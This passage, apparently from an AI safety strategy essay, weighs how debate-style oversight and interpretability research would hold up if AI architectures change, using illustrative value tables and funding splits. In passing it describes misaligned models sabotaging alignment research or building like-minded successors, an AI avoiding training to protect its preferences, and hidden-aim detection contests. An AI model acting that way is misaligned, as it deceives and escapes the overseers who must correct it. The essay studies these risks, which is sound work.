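How quickly it would do so is unclear. The injection result held up when Grant and colleagues cut the fine-tuning data to about a tenth, so some findings survive quite different amounts of training, but others may not. The SmolVLA robot fine-tuned on one set of tasks never succeeded in 500 attempts without an instruction. Another SmolVLA, fine-tuned on a different set, succeeded on 82% of its easy tasks without an instruction and 85% with one. The tasks differed as well as the training, so the comparison isn't clean, but anyone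 who had concluded from the first robot that SmolVLA depends on its instructions would have been wrong about the second.

Refitting probes takes little compute. A developer could run the same labelled films through the model every night and check whether the old probes still worked. Sparse autoencoders are a bigger problem, since Young got almost entirely different features just by retraining one on the same model. Neither method would detect a concept that the system had learned that day and nobody had labelled.

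Each debate at least uses the system as it is at that moment, but the evidence that the debaters are honest goes out of date. The regular resets in Buhl and colleagues' safety case would also erase what a system like this had learned. Byrnes agrees with them that constant learning from rewards would correct many mistakes as they happened, with two exceptions: harm that nobody can undo, and an AI that avoids trying something so that training can't change its preferences about it. Buhl and colleagues make almost the same exceptions, though they started from language models and debate.

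### How far the ranking reverses

Interpretability is ahead of oversight protocols for systems that have no language. Researchers have run probes on video models and got sensible results, while debate would first need a new kind of evidence or something to speak for the model. The protocols also lose most of their advantage in guarantees, because an honest debater has to predict what a person would say, and a model trained on videos of rolling balls can't do that.

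The lead is small. Finding where a model stores the direction of a ball is much easier than finding out whether it intends harm, and none of the studies here tested a system that was large, still learning and not a transformer. A few good experiments on such a system could widen or narrow the lead.

The reversal also depends on the system never learning language, which seems unlikely for the AI that people worry about most. An AI needs language to run a company, do research or persuade someone to hand over a password. Once it has language, it can debate. The developers would then need to check whether what it says in the debate is related to what it is about to do, and for π0.5 that required examining the model's internals.

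## Dividing research effort when the future architecture is unknown

Funders have to divide money between oversight protocols and interpretability before anyone knows what kind of AI will matter most. Protocols seem to transfer better to a new network that still uses language, while interpretability seems to transfer better to a system that doesn't. The best division therefore depends on how likely each kind of change is.

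### Expected retained value

For each possible future, estimate the fraction r of a research line's present value that would survive. Multiply it by the probability p of that future, then add the results:

expected retained value = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃

The numbers below are only illustrative. Their order follows the evidence on each kind of change, but nobody has measured them.

| Future | Probability | Protocols retain | Interpretability retains |
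|---|---|---|---|
| No change of architecture | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| New network that still uses language | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| System without language | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Protocols score 0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.855. The same sum for interpretability gives 0.81.

Both lines keep everything if the architecture doesn't change, so the 0.60 probability of no change affects the size of the gap but not which line is ahead. The leader depends on q, the probability that the new system has no language, given that there is a change. After a change, protocols retain 0.9 − 0.7q on average and interpretability retains 0.6 − 0.2q, so interpretability leads only if q is above 0.6. In the example, q is 0.15 ÷ 0.40, or 0.375, so protocols lead. A q above 0.6 seems too high for the AI that people worry about most, which would need language to do much of what they fear.

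### A robust bet and a hedge

A robust bet has a high average value across futures, while a hedge keeps its value in futures where other investments lose theirs. Protocols are the more robust bet in this example. Interpretability is a hedge for someone who has already invested in protocols, because it retains twice as much value as protocols do in the future without language.

| Division of the budget | Retained if the new network uses language | Retained if the system has no language |
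|---|---|---|
| All on protocols | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Half on each | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| All on interpretability | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Whether to hedge depends on how bad it would be to have very little useful research left. If every unit of surviving research is worth the same, the whole budget should go to protocols. If every doubling of surviving research is worth the same, so that going from 0.2 to 0.4 matters as much as going from 0.4 to 0.8, an exactly even split is best. Compared with spending everything on protocols, an even split leaves 50% more useful research in the worst future and about 17% less in the middle one.

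Neither oversight protocols nor interpretability is a very good hedge against a change of architecture, because debate and the newest interpretability tools both depend on language. However a funder divides the money between them, no more than 0.4 of the research's value would remain if future AI systems did not use language.

Diminishing returns are a separate reason to split the budget. Suppose progress in each line grows with the square root of spending, so that four times the money buys twice the progress. If the two lines' contributions add up, protocols' lead of 0.855 to 0.81 justifies only a slight difference in funding, and the best division is 53% for protocols and 47% for interpretability. An even split does almost as well, while spending everything on protocols gives up 27% of the possible value.

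Irving made a similar argument when 80,000 Hours asked whether Resolution would put everything into one line of research if superintelligence seemed close. He said he would need to be very confident in one area to stop funding the others. He also expects people to be arguing about how close superintelligence is until perhaps a week before someone trains it, so it may never be obvious when to concentrate on one area.

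### Weak points of the calculation

The calculation leaves out how much each line of research is worth today. If interpretability is currently worth 6% more than protocols, it comes out ahead in the example. Nobody can measure the worth of a research field that precisely, so the gap between 0.855 and 0.81 is too small to decide between them by itself. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the extra safety from a large interpretability investment with what the same resources would achieve elsewhere. This is the right comparison, but nobody has a reliable way to make it.

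Each line also contains very different kinds of work. A figure of 0.9 may be reasonable for debates over finished statements, but it is much too high for chain-of-thought monitoring if the new network reasons in vectors. If protocols as a whole retained 0.72 in that future instead of 0.9, the two lines would tie. Interpretability work varies as much, since refitting a probe is far easier than tracing a circuit.

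Adding the two lines' contributions also assumes that each is useful without the other, but Buhl and colleagues' safety case for debate would probably need white-box techniques too. A developer who needs both should multiply the fractions instead. In the future without language, that leaves 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and extra money should go to whichever line is limiting the other.

### Running old experiments on a new system

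The example treats lost research as permanently lost, but researchers can measure a lost finding again. Research on language models could transfer to a different kind of AI directly, when researchers apply the same experiments, tools and training methods to the new system, or indirectly, when language models help people build, test and oversee it.

Tests that look only at behaviour transfer most directly to a new architecture. To test whether an AI can break into a computer network, researchers need a network and a way to score the attempt. They could also repeat many experiments on deliberately misaligned models. In one, a team trains a model to pursue a hidden aim and other teams try to discover it. This contest would work with any AI that people can train to do specific things, and teams repeating it would already know which comparisons and controls they needed.

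Some interpretability methods may also transfer directly. Any one task requires only a small part of what a general-purpose AI has learned, so only a small part should be active at a time. Methods that look for a few active features could therefore work on unfamiliar networks, whether or not those networks store features in superposition. If different systems also learn similar representations of the world, researchers might translate a new system's activations into those of a familiar language model and use their existing tools on the result. So far, the comparison between Mamba and Pythia supports this mainly for simple features.

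An old experiment may run smoothly on a new system but no longer measure the same thing. A questionnaire that predicts flattery in chatbots may predict nothing about an AI trained differently. An aim that researchers train into a new system may differ from one that would arise naturally, and the new system may be better than older ones at recognising tests.

Irving gave 80,000 Hours an example from Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot he worked on around 2022. Sparrow had learned to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions properly but readily wrote horribly racist poems. A test on factual questions did not predict how the same model would behave on another kind of text. Newer models may generalise better, but a different architecture with different training data would be a much larger change than a switch to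 poetry.

### Language models as builders of their successors

If language models do much of the research that produces a new architecture, their alignment matters even if the new system soon replaces them. Misaligned models could sabotage the work or build a successor that shares their aims.

Shah and colleagues describe a hopeful scenario they call bootstrapping, in which each generation of aligned AI helps to align the next. They argue that only training an aligned model makes this possible. Security measures and monitoring may stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but they can't make it do its best at research that people find hard to check.

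Indirect transfer narrows the gap between the two research lines. Suppose half the value of each comes from making today's language models better research assistants, and this half survives every change of architecture. The losses in the example are then halved, so protocols score 0.9275 and interpretability 0.905, which is half the original gap. Work that helps to align current models may therefore deserve more effort than its chances of direct transfer alone would justify.

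Developers could also use a trusted language model to monitor the new system or judge its debates, though that would help less if the system doesn't communicate in words. But better-aligned language models might also be better at capabilities research, which would bring the new system sooner and leave less time to prepare.

### The price of repeating a study

Suppose researchers can recreate any lost work with a fraction c of the original effort. The loss in each future then shrinks from 1 − r to c(1 − r). If c is a quarter, protocols score 0.964 and interpretability 0.953, and the gap is a quarter of what it was. As c falls, it matters less which line of research transfers better, as long as there is time to repeat the work.

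The computation needed to interpret medium-sized models is already affordable. Barez and colleagues report that training cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that help trace computation across layers, can take thousands of GPU-hours on a model with 9 billion parameters. At an assumed $3 an hour, 5,000 GPU-hours would cost $15,000, probably less than the salaries of the people needed to interpret the results. But Barez and colleagues consider the method intractable for frontier models, where a developer would most need the results.

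Automation should further reduce the effort needed to repeat a published study. Resolution says in its launch announcement that coding agents have improved enough since late 2025 to make automated experiments feasible. Replication is a nearly ideal task for them because someone has already chosen the question, method and comparison.

Automation may help less with deciding what a repeated result means. Resolution concedes that current models lack the best researchers' judgement about which experiments to run, and that mistakes in work that relies on such judgement can be very hard to catch. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Irving and others, discusses these problems at length. A bad choice in alignment research could produce a model that looks fine until it does something irreversible, whereas a bad choice in capabilities research usually produces a weak model, which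 developers notice and fix.

Automation may also reduce the work unequally for the two lines of research. Barez and colleagues describe AI agents that investigate other models, and cite work in which tools such as activation oracles gave these agents no clear advantage. If that remains true, automation will reduce the work of behavioural experiments, including tests of protocols, before it reduces the work of interpretability. Theory could benefit even more, because a computer can check a proof. Irving gives this as a reason to expect theory to be easier to automate than experiments.

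### Early work and short forecasts

If researchers will have to repeat much of today's work, they might do better to wait. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, examined this question for the Global Priorities Project in 2014. He compared planners to nearsighted people, because the shape of a distant threat is hard to see. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may discover that it was the wrong one, that other people would have done the work anyway, or that new tools have made the work easy.

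Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. But early work to choose a better direction, or to bring in more people, could be worth ten times as much as it would be later. By this argument, researchers should put off mapping the circuits of one transformer but start training people who could map circuits in any network.

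The argument has exceptions. Ord noted that some research has to start early because each stage depends on the one before, but was unsure how many years this would justify. In debate theory, for example, researchers needed several years to get from discovering obfuscated arguments to finding protocols that partly deal with them. Specific research can also show whether a problem is real, which helps people choose what to do next.

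Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. Forecast timelines are now much shorter. Irving's single most likely scenario is superintelligence within two to three years. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. In July 2026, Ord told Rob Wiblin that artificial general intelligence could easily be more than a decade away.

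A short forecast leaves less time to learn which research is best, but also less time for the architecture to change. Suppose the chance of a change is 5% a year and, as in the example, 37.5% of possible changes lead to systems without language. The original probabilities, which included a 40% chance of change, then correspond to a wait of about ten years.

| Years until dangerous AI | Chance of a change by then | Protocols retain | Interpretability retains |
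|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.965 | 0.954 |
| 12 | 46% | 0.833 | 0.782 |
| 30 | 79% | 0.715 | 0.627 |

If Irving is right about the dates, both hedges keep nearly all of their value, so the choice between them matters very little. At 30 years, losses are much larger and the gap between the two hedges is about eight times as wide.

However, the constant 5% rate may be badly wrong for the shortest forecasts. People who make them usually expect AI to speed up AI research, including the search for new architectures. If research ran ten times faster, two years would bring twenty years of progress, and the chance of a change would rise from 10% to 64%. Ord thinks self-improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, so people with longer forecasts may also expect less of this acceleration. So a short forecast alone is weak evidence that the transformer will last.

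*Broad Timelines* warns against relying on a single date. Transformers did not exist nine years before the essay, and Ord thinks the core technologies of AI may well have changed again by 2035. Ord therefore recommends being less enthusiastic about work tailored to present conditions and more open to foundational research and new fields. On Ord's forecast, a project that takes five years to produce results has about a 1 in 5 chance of coming too late, so it keeps 80% of its expected value.

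One commenter disagreed, giving even odds that AI research would be fully automated within five years. The commenter thought most people should focus on short timelines, because a world that has changed little is easier to plan for and such work usually transfers well to longer timelines. Whether work also transfers to a new architecture depends largely on what it produces. A reusable debate package or a person trained in interpretability would still be useful in 2038, but a catalogue of one 2026 model's features probably wouldn't.

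### What laboratories and funders are betting on

Shah and colleagues base Google DeepMind's safety plan on the assumption that AI development will stay within the current paradigm. They want an "anytime" approach, with measures that a developer could put in place whenever dangerous AI arrives. Their evidence that progress can continue extends only to 2030, but they expect the paradigm to last longer because companies have invested heavily in it, continued progress gives them little reason to look elsewhere, and no alternative is mature. They acknowledge that if leading AI systems keep needing exponentially more computation, developers will need more and more capital, which would make cheaper alternatives more attractive.

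They distinguish two ways the assumption could fail. If progress within the paradigm stalls, much of their research becomes less relevant, but so does the danger. If a new paradigm replaces it, many of their plans stop being appropriate while the danger remains, so a hedge is most valuable in this case.

The plan's scope also depends on architecture. It doesn't directly address the risk that an AI's goals will drift as it learns new concepts on the job. One reason is that transformers give up some capacity for step-by-step reasoning so that developers can train them on many tokens in parallel. Shah and colleagues suggest that reasoning powerful enough to cause this drift may not arise without significant architectural innovation. A new architecture could therefore introduce a risk they deferred, as well as weaken some of their tools.

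Resolution is pursuing a more varied set of approaches. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that applies learning theory to alignment, founded it in June 2026 and aim to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its areas of interest include scalable oversight, learning theory, game theory and personas (patterns of related traits that models pick up in training). The founders think any of these approaches might fail, and hope that partial successes will fill each other's gaps. For example, oversight theorists can describe a game in which honesty is the winning strategy, and learning theorists can study whether training would lead a model to adopt it.

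This mainly hedges against bad ideas, and only partly against a change of architecture. Persona research depends heavily on human text, because models learn from it which traits go together. Much of Irving's favourite combination (personas, scalable oversight and learning dynamics) could therefore lose value if future systems don't learn from language.

A $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving funds the portfolio. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", as quoted in Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The money will pay for small and medium-sized experiments but no large training runs. Resolution could therefore try its ideas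 on small models with new architectures, but would need a partner to test them at full scale.

The UK's Alignment Project funds many outside researchers. It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. UK AISI, the government institute that runs it, later announced the first 60 grants and an increase in total funding to £27 million. Each grant can be up to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. OpenAI commits $7.5 million to the project in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* and says it wants to support conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside frontier laboratories. Funding many independent groups makes it more likely that some of the work will survive a change of architecture, even if nobody chose the grants for that purpose.

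None of these organisations appears to have published an estimate of how much of its research would still be useful after a change of architecture. Even rough estimates would show whether several lines of research that seem separate all depend on language.

### Theory meant to hold for any trained network

A third option is to look for theory that applies to trained networks in general. Shah and colleagues say the science of deep learning, agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems) and formal methods deserve investment as longer-term bets, although their own plan focuses on techniques that developers can use now. Two research programmes show what such theory might look like.

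The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, works on heuristic arguments, which estimate how a network will behave from its structure when a full proof would be too hard. One use is to estimate the probability of very rare behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves only when two internal conditions occur together, and one occurs on 1 in 10,000 inputs and the other on 1 in 100,000. If the conditions are independent, the model misbehaves on one input in a billion, so testers would need to try about a billion random inputs to expect a single case. If the conditions tend to occur together, the rate could be as high as 1 in 100,000. A good heuristic argument must therefore account for how the parts of the network are related. This work is closer to interpretability than to debate, but the question of how a network will behave, given its structure, makes sense for any network.

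Singular learning theory, which Timaeus works on, studies which solutions a learning system prefers. For an idealised learner that weighs all possible solutions by Bayes's rule, a region of similar solutions has a score of roughly

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average error of the best solution in the region, and λ measures the region's complexity. The learner selects the region with the lowest F. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.10 and λ = 20, and a complicated one has L = 0.09 and λ = 50. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution has the lower F, at 238 against 435. With 100,000, the complicated one does, at 9,576 against 10,230. The switch happens at about 31,000 examples, so a system can change how it solves a problem only because it is trained on more data.

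The formula has no term for attention or language, so the theorem may transfer perfectly to a new architecture. But researchers have to estimate λ separately for each network, and real training only approximates the idealised learner. Resolution also expects the theory to show when developers should intervene in training, but not what behaviour they should aim for, so people would still need some form of oversight.

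The larger doubt is whether theory like this will produce anything developers can use. Resolution acknowledges that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet influenced deep learning at frontier scale. It aims to prove safety guarantees only for training processes that satisfy certain assumptions, not for neural networks themselves. Irving hopes the right definitions are still missing because so few people have looked for them, and that some of this work might take only six months or a year.

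Suppose, for illustration, that interpretability has a 50% chance of becoming useful for safety and would retain 0.4 of its value in the future without language. Its expected value there would be 0.2. If general theory retained 0.95 of its value, it would be the better hedge as long as its own chance of becoming useful was above about 21%.
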